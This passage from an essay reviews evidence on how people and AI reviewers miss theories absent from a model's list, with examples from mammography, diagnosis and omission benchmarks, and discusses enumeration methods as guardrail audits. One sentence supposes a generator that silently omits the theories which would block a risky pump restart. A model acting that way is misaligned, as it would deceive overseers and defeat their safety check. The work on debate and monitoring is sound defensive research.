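Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 women, half of whom had cancer. The readers could see a detection tool's marks when they decided which women to recall for more tests. The researchers had chosen cases so that the tool failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, leaving nine without any marks and marking only the wrong places on eleven.

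The readers recalled just 52% of the women with cancer. This was so low that the researchers showed the same mammograms, without the marks, to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

| Cases | Correct decisions with the tool | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the tool marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers with no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
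| Healthy women (30) | 90% | 86% |

The difference between the groups was largest for cancers the tool had not marked. The readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with the tool also recalled fewer healthy women and fewer of the correctly marked cancers, so they may have been a little more reluctant to recall anyone, though neither difference was statistically significant. Subtracting the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers from the 25-point gap on unmarked ones still leaves 16 points. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Without those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the tool and 54% without it.

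The readers with the tool had good reason to trust it. All of them had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed a much smaller share of the cancers, and nobody warned them that it would do worse this time. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same share as before.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways the absence of marks could have misled readers. They may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly, or they may have seen something doubtful and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it. The second possibility is more worrying at the waterworks, where an engineer might think of a crack and then drop the idea because the generator hadn't proposed it.

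Later experiments found the same pattern. According to *The message matters* (2024), people miss fewer cancers when the tool marks them correctly, but when it fails, they miss more than people who have no tool. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (2022), some participants searched each image before seeing the marks, then confirmed or changed their answer. They missed fewer cancers overall than participants who saw the marks from the start, and raised no more false alarms. However, they missed 11% of the correctly marked cancers, compared with 6% for the other group.

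The instructions in the 2004 study also told readers to look at the films before the marks, so advice alone may not be enough. It would probably be safer to keep the generator's list locked until the engineers have submitted their own.

### Doctors reading a model's diagnoses

A list of possible diagnoses is more like a list of theories than marks on an X-ray are. Each diagnosis is a readable explanation of the symptoms, and the right one may be missing from the list.

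Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly divided 101 American radiologists into four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. Another saw a single diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, a third saw its ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the fourth saw one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI. Those who saw five diagnoses were right only 2.5 points more often, a difference that could easily be chance.

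When the model's top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the five-item list gave the same wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was sound. Those who saw the other two formats did so about 25% to 31% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options creates an "illusion of completeness", and they cite later research on Fischhoff's fault trees in support.

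The trial doesn't establish that explanation, though it is plausible. The top diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases in the list format and in only four in the reasoning format, so the groups weren't responding to the same errors. In three of the seven, the right diagnosis was further down the list, so participants who were misled had trusted the ranking rather than failed to notice that a diagnosis was absent. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the list group did about as well as the reasoning group.

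Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked at missing items more directly in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*. They asked 28 hospital doctors to each diagnose five cases, first alone, then after seeing ten diagnoses from a model, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. When the model's list left out the right disease, the doctors' answers mostly stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning didn't help. This suggests that doctors seldom repair an incomplete list just by reading it carefully. However, every doctor saw a list, so the study doesn't show how many would have found the disease with more time and no list.

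Training and experience give only partial protection. NEJM Clinician summarised a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors still did significantly worse than those who got error-free suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with advice from a simulated AI. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Both experiments tested wrong advice rather than omissions, which give a reader nothing to disagree with.

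There is also good evidence that a machine's list can widen a person's own. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google model built for diagnosis, on 302 difficult published cases. Two doctors read each case, and each wrote a list of possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works, and the other could also use AMIE. When revising, doctors added the right diagnosis in 73 cases with AMIE and 37 with searching alone. They dropped it in 11 cases with AMIE and 12 without. The average list grew from about 6.4 diagnoses to 7.6 with AMIE and 6.9 with searching alone.

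The effect on beginners can be larger. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the right top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

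So a good generator will probably add more to a reviewer's thinking than it takes away, especially if the reviewer writes a list first, as the doctors in the AMIE study did. But these averages come from models whose gaps were presumably accidental. A generator that left out only the few theories that would block a restart could have an equally good average.

### Whether an AI reviewer can find an absence

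The reviewer could be an AI model, but models seem to be weaker at listing possibilities than at choosing an answer. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, reported in 2026 that 21 models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information. But every model failed on more than 80% of the questions that asked for a list of possible diagnoses, according to 2 Minute Medicine. Any answer that wasn't fully correct counted as a failure, and Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* notes that the researchers had switched off web search and reasoning.

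Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a much simpler task in *AbsenceBench*. They gave each model a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score, called F1, is high only if a model finds most of the missing lines and lists few lines that are still there.

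Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the 14 models, averaging 71%, and no model scored above 40% on the code. When the researchers inserted stray lines instead of removing lines, the three models they tested this way scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code. A short conventional program could have solved the original task perfectly by comparing the two documents.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to draw information from relevant parts of a text. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing to pick out. To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had deleted one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average rose from 67% to 83%, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40% to 62%. This fits the explanation, but the marker also showed where every gap was, which would help a person just as much.

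The models tested in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or earlier, and an AI agent that can write and run code can now solve the task by writing the comparison program. Fu and colleagues warned that a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could find missing evidence or reasoning. At the waterworks, nobody has a complete list to compare with the shortened one.

More recent evidence on this harder kind of omission comes from medical notes that AI tools write from recorded consultations. Clinics often have a second model, called a judge, check these notes against the transcript. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. They then measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the intact version, which would happen half the time by guessing. Across eight designs, judges did so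 for 79% to 94% of the added or altered facts, but only 50% to 63% of the omitted ones.

Rewording the instructions, taking votes among judges and optimising the prompt automatically didn't make the judges usable. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but the version that caught the most omissions still flagged only 37% of the notes that had them, along with 6% of complete notes. In an earlier study of planted errors, physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes, so Fox and colleagues think the weakness is characteristic of machine judges rather than of reviewing in general.

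The improvement depended on the transcript, which contained every fact the judge had to look for. The pressure record at the waterworks doesn't mention a cracked main, so an AI reviewer there would have to think of possible causes before it could check whether the list included them. It would also have to act on what it found. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that models sometimes recognise that a question lacks essential information but still give a definite answer.

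### A second generator or an opponent

If a reviewer has to produce its own theories, it could simply be a second generator. It would receive the same pressure record but not the first generator's list, because reading a list can influence the theories a reviewer comes up with, as the puzzles about area X showed. Software would then compare the two lists and send any new theory to the estimator.

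Only one generator has to propose the crack. The estimator then scores it, as it would if an engineer had added it, and the guardrail blocks the restart. Since the estimator should also give nonsense a low probability, the second generator doesn't need to be better than the first, or even honest.

Debate gives the second system a reason to look for problems. AI safety researchers have proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person. Here, one would argue for the restart and the other against it. Unlike the contractor in the earlier example, who gained by keeping quiet about a cracked main, the system arguing against the restart would gain by mentioning it. That system would also concentrate on improbable theories with extreme predictions, whose omission does the most damage.

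That incentive may lead the guardrail to block many safe restarts, because an opponent that tries thousands of alarming theories will tend to find those whose probability the estimator overrates. The system arguing for the restart can attack such theories, but the judge still has to decide which side is right. If neither side has learned that mains crack under load, the debate will cover only the sensor and the valve.

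### Whether two models miss the same theories

The value of a second generator depends on how often both miss the same thing. Suppose each of two generators misses the right theory in 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss it in 10% × 10%, or 1%, of cases. If they miss it in exactly the same cases, the figure stays at 10% and the second generator adds nothing. (It could also be below 1% if developers managed to build the second generator to be strong where the first was weak.)

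Independence is hard to achieve, because some theories are harder to think of than others. Imagine that one case in ten is obscure and each generator misses the right theory in 80% of those, but in only about 2.2% of ordinary cases. Each still misses 10% overall. Even if the generators have nothing else in common, both miss the theory in

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.022 × 0.022 = 6.4% of cases.

Adding more generators of the same kind helps slowly.

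| Number of generators | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if the same cases are hard for each | All miss it, if their gaps coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.3% | 10% |

The best-known evidence that different language models give similar answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Jiang and colleagues. In their main example, they asked 25 models 50 times each for a metaphor about time, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If theory generators were that similar, a second one would be nearly useless for finding what the first left out.

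Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and, unlike the original study, found only one large cluster. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, and the rest were spread across less common comparisons, including a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Answers from 43 of the original study's models followed the same pattern, with the river in 90% and weaving in only 3%. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the team tried.

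They also criticised how the original study measured similarity. It counted two answers as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8, but 20% to 32% of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas also did. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Neither study compared the models with people, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind exists.

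For finding omissions, the less common metaphors matter more than the river. Two good generators should agree that a cold sensor is the leading explanation, but the waterworks needs to know whether the second generator's less common theories include those the first one lacks. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't test whether every model has the same less common metaphors. They did find that these metaphors came mostly from five models that tended to offer several at once. A generator that has to give one theory may therefore leave out much of what it could have proposed.

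The study of rare blood diseases gives more direct evidence that models share gaps. Yu and colleagues tested seven models from six companies on 158 patient records, asking each for the ten most likely diagnoses. All seven did poorly on the same four of the nine diseases. Those diseases generally had fewer publications, and their patients' records contained fewer keywords that pointed to the diagnosis. A new model from another company would be limited by the same sparse literature and vague records, as in the obscure cases in the table. The models may still have failed on different patients with those diseases, in which case combining their lists would help somewhat.

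Asking one model repeatedly takes less work than building another. When Yu and colleagues ran each model five times on the same record, the lists often differed considerably, and the more accurate models tended to vary more. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Rerunning a model and changing its prompt can both bring out theories it seldom proposes, but probably not those it has learned to avoid. A second model from the same developer may have learned to avoid the same ones.

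Engineers could first measure how much the two generators' misses overlap. They might take 1,000 past faults whose causes are now known, give both generators only the evidence available at the time, and count how many causes each missed and how many both missed. If each missed 100, about 10 shared misses would suggest that the generators miss causes independently, while 64 would match the example with obscure cases. The faults would have to be absent from both generators' training data. The test would also leave out faults whose causes nobody found, and the generators' misses may well overlap most on those.

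## Listing every theory that a grammar allows

Engineers can test how often two generators miss the same cause only on faults whose causes someone eventually found. A list of every possible theory would remove that restriction. A computer can write one if the format for theories is a grammar, meaning a finite set of symbols with rules for combining them, and someone limits the size of a theory. Writing out every theory within that limit is called enumeration. An ordinary program could then compare the full list with a generator's list and find the theories the generator left out.

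### A grammar with five symbols

Suppose theories about the water pressure can use only five symbols: C (the night is cold), L (the main is under heavy load), "not", "and" and "or". The theory "C" means that the pressure drops on every cold night and at no other time. If each expression can have at most three symbols, the grammar allows 14 expressions. Two are single letters, two have "not" before a letter, two have "not not" before a letter, and eight join two letters with "and" or "or".

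Next, a program merges the expressions that always make the same predictions. "Not not C", "C and C" and "C or C" are long ways of writing C, and "L and C" duplicates "C and L". Six theories remain. The program then tests them against the record, in which the pressure dropped on cold nights with a heavy load and held steady on warm nights with a light one. "Not C" and "not L" fail, which leaves four.

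| Theory | Cold night, heavy load (recorded: drop) | Warm night, light load (recorded: steady) | Warm night, heavy load (the restart) | On the generator's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | drop | steady | steady | yes |
| C and L | drop | steady | steady | yes |
| L | drop | steady | drop | no |
| C or L | drop | steady | drop | no |

The generator proposed two theories that fit the record perfectly, and the comparison shows that it left out two more. Only the omitted theories predict a drop if someone restarts the pump on a warm night. If each extra symbol divides a theory's prior by five, L has the same prior as C, and "C or L" has the same prior as "C and L". The full list therefore gives a 50% chance of a drop after the restart, while the generator's list gives zero.

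Making this comparison doesn't require understanding pipes, but someone had to include L among the symbols. Without L, the program would have found only one theory that fitted the record, C, and would have reported that one-item list as complete.

### Counting causal graphs

A machine can also list theories written as causal graphs. Each arrow runs from a cause to a direct effect, and researchers usually require the graph to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Three labelled variables, such as temperature, valve position and pressure, allow 25 acyclic graphs: one with no arrows, six with one, twelve with two and six with three.

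MathWorld's *Acyclic Digraph* gives a formula for a(n), the number of acyclic graphs on n variables:

a(n) = sum over k from 1 to n of (−1)^(k−1) × (n choose k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k), with a(0) = 1

Every acyclic graph has at least one variable with no arrow leaving it. For each possible number k of such variables, the formula multiplies the number of ways to choose them, the number of ways to include or omit an arrow from each remaining variable to each chosen one, and the number of acyclic graphs on the remaining variables. The terms alternate in sign to correct for graphs counted more than once. For three variables, the sum is 36 − 12 + 1 = 25.

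The totals in the next table come from OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The last column assumes that a computer can score a million graphs a second.

| Variables | Acyclic graphs | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | almost none |
| 4 | 543 | almost none |
| 5 | 29,281 | 0.03 seconds |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 4 seconds |
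| 7 | 1.1 billion | 19 minutes |
| 8 | 784 billion | 9 days |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 38 years |
| 10 | 4.2 × 10^18 | 132,000 years |

A stricter size limit still leaves too many graphs to score in practice. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) on n labeled nodes* (2026) counts only graphs in which no variable has more than three direct causes. For ten variables, this removes more than 99% of the graphs, but scoring the remaining 3.2 × 10^16 would take about a thousand years.

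### Comparing a generator with the full posterior

Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, used a complete list to check a GFlowNet, the kind of generator that Bengio, a co-author of the paper, favours for the Scientist AI. They trained the network to draw causal graphs one arrow at a time, with probabilities meant to match the posterior. For five variables, they also scored all 29,281 possible graphs to calculate the posterior exactly, which they considered feasible only up to that size.

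They did this for 20 different true graphs, with 100 data points from each. The GFlowNet's probabilities for each possible arrow, and for longer causal paths, correlated strongly with the exact probabilities. This is good evidence that a GFlowNet can learn a small posterior well, but it is a less direct test for omissions, because a missing graph with a posterior probability of 0.5% would barely change any arrow's probability. An auditor with the full list could instead check each graph and calculate the trajectory-balance loss on graphs the generator never sampled.

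They had no such list for a larger problem, where they applied the GFlowNet to measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells. About 3 × 10^22 graphs are possible for 11 proteins. An older sampling method found a group of graphs that the GFlowNet had missed and that scored higher than any it had found. The omission may not have mattered much, because even the best-scoring graph among so many can have very little probability.

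An exact answer sometimes doesn't require listing every graph. With the usual scoring rules, a graph's log-score is the sum of one term per variable, and each term depends only on that variable and its direct causes. Eleven variables therefore have only 11 × 2^10, or 11,264, possible terms. Daniel Eaton and Kevin Murphy had used this to calculate the exact probability of each arrow between the proteins, using data that included experiments. On a measure of how well such probabilities pick out the arrows in a reference graph, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the exact method scored 0.816 and Deleu and colleagues' GFlowNet scored 0.700 on the same data.

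Such a calculation counts every graph, so no generator can leave one out, but it can answer only certain questions. Eaton and Murphy's method gives the probability of each arrow but not a distribution over whole graphs. A guardrail would need that distribution if the harm depended on several arrows together.

Observations often can't show which way an arrow in a graph runs, so some graphs always fit them equally well. Merging such graphs reduces the 25 on three variables to 11 groups, but it would be a mistake at the waterworks, because graphs in the same group can predict different results when someone acts. Turning the valve by hand will change the pressure if the valve's position affects the pressure, but may do nothing if the pressure moves the valve. A program that kept one graph from each group could delete the only one that predicted harm.

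### Every equation up to a given length

Scientists have used enumeration on open questions, most thoroughly in astrophysics. Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits a set of data. Most symbolic regression programs start with random equations, keep the best and alter them, so they may never try some good equations. In *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression*, Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira (2022) instead tried every equation up to a chosen length.

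Complexity here means the number of symbols in an equation, so a straight line, θ₀ + θ₁ × x, has complexity 5. Some symbols, such as +, take two arguments, others take one, and variables and constants take none. The program first works out which arrangements of these three kinds make a complete equation. For four symbols, only 4 of the 81 arrangements do. It then fills each valid arrangement with every suitable symbol and looks for duplicates. For example, it treats θ₀ × x and x ÷ θ₀ as the same equation because θ₀ can take whatever value fits best.

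With eight symbols and a maximum complexity of ten, the program produced 5.2 million valid expressions but only 134,234 different equations, so each equation was written in about 39 ways on average. The program fitted the equations to the data and ranked them by description length, the amount of information needed to state the equation and correct its errors. Shorter equations and closer fits both score better, as they do when one multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

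Bartlett and colleagues applied this to the expansion of the universe. The standard Friedmann equation sets the square of the expansion rate equal to θ₀ + θ₁x³, where x measures how much the universe has stretched light on its way to Earth. It ranked 39th on a set of 32 measurements from ageing galaxies and 37th on data from 1,590 supernovae. The top-ranked equations were θ₀x² for the galaxies and θ₀x^x for the supernovae. A later review, *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length* (Desmond, 2025), put them at about 1,240 and 136 times as probable as the standard equation.

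These rankings don't refute the standard equation. Its rivals score better because they are shorter and make nearly the same predictions over the range where most of the data lie. When Bartlett and colleagues created artificial galaxy data from the standard equation, with errors as large as today's, they needed about 1,000 measurements for it to rank first. With errors of only 5%, ten would have been enough.

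The full list shows how many different theories the evidence leaves open. The leading equations give nearly the same results over most of the data but diverge quickly where there are few measurements. An engineer deciding whether to restart a pump under new conditions would want the same information. A list written by experts would probably have contained only the standard equation and a few well-known variants, suggesting much more agreement than the data justify.

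The same researchers found direct evidence that ordinary generators miss simple theories. They ran the exhaustive search and five other symbolic regression programs on 100,000 points that lay exactly on a curve. The exhaustive search identified the curve as the bell curve of the normal distribution, at complexity 7. Four of the other programs never found it, according to Desmond, and the fifth found it in a needlessly complicated form. All five had found the best equations up to complexity 5, only two symbols short of the correct answer.

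A complete list of theories can still lead to a confident but wrong forecast. Desmond describes a search for the equation that relates the gravity of a galaxy's visible matter to the acceleration of its stars. The full ranking gave a probability of almost 1 to one kind of behaviour in very weak gravity, beyond the range of the data. But it also did so when the data were artificial and came from an equation that behaves differently there. The prior favoured short equations, and the data were too limited to outweigh it.

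A full run at complexity 10 takes about 200 CPU-hours. With eight symbols to choose from, the time needed to generate the equations rises roughly twelvefold for each symbol added to their length. Desmond doubts that even far more computing power would extend the search by more than about one symbol, but plans a faster version that would reach about complexity 13. *The functional form of galaxy and halo luminosity and mass functions (2026)* applies the method to the number of galaxies at each brightness and mass, where the equations already in use are simple enough for an exhaustive search to cover.

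The complexity limit probably did not exclude the best equation for either set of expansion data, because the best description length occurred at complexity 5 and got worse after that. A guardrail needs more than the best equation, however, because the equation ranked 500th may be the one that predicts a burst.

### Ruling out theories without writing them down

Researchers on decision trees have found a way to cover far more theories than they could write out. A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report that there are about 8.4 × 10^18 trees with 20 possible questions and at most four in a row.

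Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, looked for all the trees that do almost as well as the best one. (The statistician Leo Breiman used the name Rashomon for the way many different models can fit the same data.) A tree's score is its error rate plus a penalty for each of its endpoints. Suppose the lowest possible score is 0.20 and the limit for inclusion is 0.22. If the finished branches of a half-built tree already add 0.23 to the score, completing the rest can't bring it under the limit. This proves that no tree that begins this way belongs on the list, so the program can discard them all, perhaps billions of trees.

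On one test dataset the program found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard method that samples trees from an approximate posterior produced 488 different ones. Other methods, which retrained ordinary tree-building programs on varied subsets of the data, produced about 20,000. Most of the trees from the sampling and retraining methods weren't good enough to be in the near-optimal set. Xin and colleagues say they wouldn't have known how little sampling finds if they hadn't built the complete set.

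Later programs are faster or easier to stop early. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees (2025)* produces the trees in order of quality, so stopping it after a thousand trees gives the best thousand. PRAXIS, by Heile and colleagues, took 35 seconds on a dataset with 472 yes-or-no features, where SORTeD took nearly 35 hours.

PRAXIS gains that speed by giving up the guarantee. It estimates how good an unfinished tree could become by completing it quickly, and discards the tree if the estimate is too poor, so a bad estimate can remove a good tree. Where an exact program had also finished, PRAXIS found more than 98% of the near-optimal trees on average. But on the largest datasets, where it would be most useful, there is no complete list to compare with. Someone checking for a missing theory there would again have to trust a generator, though one with a good record.

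The cut-off for "almost as good" can also cause omissions. At the waterworks, a rule that kept every theory at least a third as probable as the cold sensor (60%) would keep the stuck valve (25%) and drop the cracked main (15%). Without the cracked main on the list, the guardrail would allow the restart, even though the program had listed every theory its rule required. A guardrail's cut-off should depend on how much harm a theory predicts as well as how well it fits.

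### How much of a known list language models find

Small grammars make it possible to measure what a language model leaves out. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave models three kinds of puzzle for which they had listed every valid answer. In the first, the model saw which variables changed when each part of a system was disturbed, and proposed causal graphs that would explain the changes. In the second, it proposed arrangements of blocks that matched a view from above, and in the third, logical rules linking parents' traits to their offspring's. Each model usually made as many proposals as there were valid answers, so a perfect generator could have found them all.

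The best models almost always listed every theory that the grammar allowed when there were only a few. The table gives the share of allowed theories that three of these models found on harder puzzles.

| Puzzle | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs (160 valid answers) | 71% | 72% | 58% |
| Block structures (125 valid answers) | 75% | 65% | 79% |
| Inheritance rules (hardest level) | 48% | 47% | 37% |

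On the first two puzzles, every proposal from these models was valid. A reviewer who checked GPT-5's causal graphs one at a time would have found no mistakes, even though GPT-5 left out 29% of the valid graphs. The models had mostly repeated earlier answers.

More attempts didn't reliably help. When Chen and colleagues allowed three times as many proposals on the hardest inheritance rules, Claude Opus 4 found slightly more of the answers, GPT-4o slightly fewer and Gemini 2.5 Pro about ten percentage points fewer. This would make sense if a model gives most of its probability to a few answers. Suppose ten of the 160 graphs take up 99% of the probability. In 160 independent attempts, the model would find fewer than 12 different graphs on average, because only 1.6 attempts on average would produce one of the other 150.

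The models also systematically missed longer rules. In a separate comparison using the inheritance rules, none of the seven models found a valid rule with more than three logical operators, although many existed. Chen and colleagues then asked for rules of each length in turn. Grok-4 found 17% of the longer rules, three other models found about 3%, and the remaining three still found none. Such a generator would skip the kind of theory that combines several conditions, such as that a cracked main leaks only under heavy load and only when the ground is dry.

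These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. An AI agent that can write code could also write the program that lists every answer, as Chen and colleagues did. The results are more worrying for puzzles too large for such a program, where the agent would have to rely on its own proposals. For that situation, Bartlett and colleagues suggest a sensible test, which is to check a search program against an exhaustive search at low complexity. If the program misses the best equations there, nobody should trust its results at higher complexity, though finding them is weaker evidence that those results can be trusted.

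### Asking for one rival theory

An auditor often needs to know only whether any missing theory would change the answer, which may not require the whole list. Computer scientists can check this directly with a method from program synthesis, in which a computer writes a program from examples of what it should do.

In Seshia's lecture slides, one such task is to turn off the last run of 1s in a string of binary digits. The examples are 10110, which should become 10000, and 11010, which should become 11000. But a program that keeps the first run of 1s and turns off everything else also fits both examples. The two programs differ on 10101, which researchers call a distinguishing input. The intended program turns it into 10100, and the other turns it into 10000.

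Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, combined learning from examples with a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Given a candidate program T, the solver gets this problem:

find a program T′ and an input x such that T′ fits every example and T′(x) ≠ T(x)

If the solver finds a solution, the user gives the correct output for x, which rules out at least one of the two programs. The user then runs the solver again with the new example included. If the solver proves that no solution exists, every program in the grammar that fits the examples behaves exactly like T. Solvers can often prove this by eliminating large groups of programs at once, much as Xin and colleagues' program eliminated trees.

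With the five-symbol grammar and C as the candidate, the solver might return L, together with a warm night and a heavy load. An engineer could then search old logbooks for such a night, which would be safer than creating one by restarting the pump. If the pressure had held steady that night, L and "C or L" would both be wrong. C and "C and L" would still make different predictions for cold nights with a light load, but they make the same prediction for the restart. The auditor could therefore fix x as the restart from the beginning and use one query to check whether any theory that fits the record predicts a drop there, which is the question that matters for the guardrail.

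This is the strongest check a formal format allows, because the auditor never has to think of the missing theory. The engineer who lacked a manual could still have found L this way.

The query is harder with real evidence because pressure readings contain noise. Most theories fit them to some degree, so the auditor has to specify how good a fit counts. In the original waterworks example, the products of prior and likelihood for the listed theories added up to 1.70. A missing theory that made a burst certain would need a product of about 0.066 to raise the average probability of a burst to the guardrail's 5% threshold. An auditor could ask the solver for any theory with a product at least that large.

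Even if the solver proved that no such theory existed, the restart might not be safe. The cracked main had a product of 0.30. If the grammar instead split that equally among 400 theories, each placing the crack in a different section of pipe, each theory would have a product of 0.00075, far below 0.066. Together they would still raise the chance of a burst to 14.6%. The auditor would need the total weight of all the dangerous theories, and adding up solutions is usually much harder than finding one.

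The solver may also run out of time. In that case, the auditor learns very little about whether a rival exists.

### Scoring costs and the choice of symbols

Scoring theories sometimes takes longer than listing them. Each equation in the astrophysics work took a fraction of a second to evaluate, but a theory about a water main might require an hour-long simulation of stress in the pipe. Scoring 29,281 such theories one after another would take more than three years. An engineer could first use quick approximations to discard most of them, but this would carry the same risk as PRAXIS.

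Giving a theory a poor score can have almost the same effect as leaving it out. Bartlett and colleagues fitted each equation from up to 30 random starting points, because a single attempt might settle on bad values for the equation's constants. Their guarantee of finding the best equation holds only if the fitting succeeds.

The choice of symbols also affects the scores. The exhaustive search had no symbol for the number 3, so it wrote x³ as x × x × x, which made the standard cosmological equation two symbols longer. With the shorter form, the equation would have ranked 38th and 34th instead of 39th and 37th. The difference is small here, but a theory that needed a longer workaround could rank much lower.

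In other cases the choice removes theories altogether. Most programs that list decision trees first turn each measurement into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the pressure is below 4 bar. If the danger begins at 3.6 bar, there may be no combination of those questions that captures it. *ArborEnum (2026)* avoids this by working with the original measurements. Its experiments show that coarse questions can hide many good trees and even make important measurements look irrelevant.

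Whoever designs the grammar therefore has some of the influence that the generator had before. But a grammar is much shorter than the list it produces, and its designer can fix it before anyone knows which restart is at issue. Repairing it can also take little extra computation. For example, adding the pipe's condition to temperature, valve position and pressure would increase the number of causal graphs only from 25 to 543.

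Experts may also want to penalise theories that the grammar allows but nobody would believe. In a search for equations describing the very early universe, the best-scoring one was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), which Desmond thinks is unlikely to come from sensible physics. Desmond's alternative prior favours equations that resemble those in published theories, and using it produced more plausible results. It also makes unfamiliar kinds of theory less probable, so some theories missing from the literature are listed but get low scores.

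No comparable list exists for theories written in natural language, because sentences have no fixed length limit and no program can reliably tell whether two sentences state the same theory. Even with a length limit, there would be too many strings to list. "The main has a crack that widens under load" has nine words, and a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^27 strings of that length, nearly all of them nonsense.

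A restricted form of English can be both readable and finite. Suppose every theory must have the form "the [part] has [a fault] when [a condition holds]", with 50 parts, 30 faults and 20 conditions allowed. That makes 30,000 sentences, which a computer could list and an estimator could score. An engineer could read the 100 parts, faults and conditions in a few minutes and notice whether "crack" was among them. Allowing two faults at once would produce about 450 million pairs of sentences, and allowing three would produce about 4.5 trillion combinations. The engineer has to set a limit on the number of faults and decide how much probability to leave for theories beyond it.

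## Reserving probability for unlisted theories

A size limit leaves out some theories, and a generator's list can too. An estimator could allow for them without naming them by giving some probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed theories is true. At the waterworks, the catch-all is that neither a cold sensor (theory A) nor a stuck valve (theory B) caused the pressure drops. An engineer can give it some probability without having thought of a cracked main (theory C).

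The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed the catch-all in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind while reasoning with probabilities. Without one, the probabilities of the listed theories add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a theory that someone proposes later. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, shows why gathering evidence can't fix this. Updating multiplies a theory's probability by some factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero. Physicists who reasoned without a catch-all would have given general relativity a probability of zero when Einstein proposed it, and would have had to keep it there whatever they observed.

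### A hypothesis with no definite predictions

The catch-all needs a likelihood as well as a prior, and it is hard to see what that likelihood could be. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* gives an example from astronomy. If the Earth's rotation completely explains the Sun's apparent motion, then, with suitable background assumptions, astronomers should see parallax, a small shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars. If that hypothesis is false, the Earth might stand still, and there would be no parallax, or the Earth and the Sun might both move, and there would be. The probability of parallax if the hypothesis is false therefore depends on how much weight each possibility deserves, including possibilities nobody has described.

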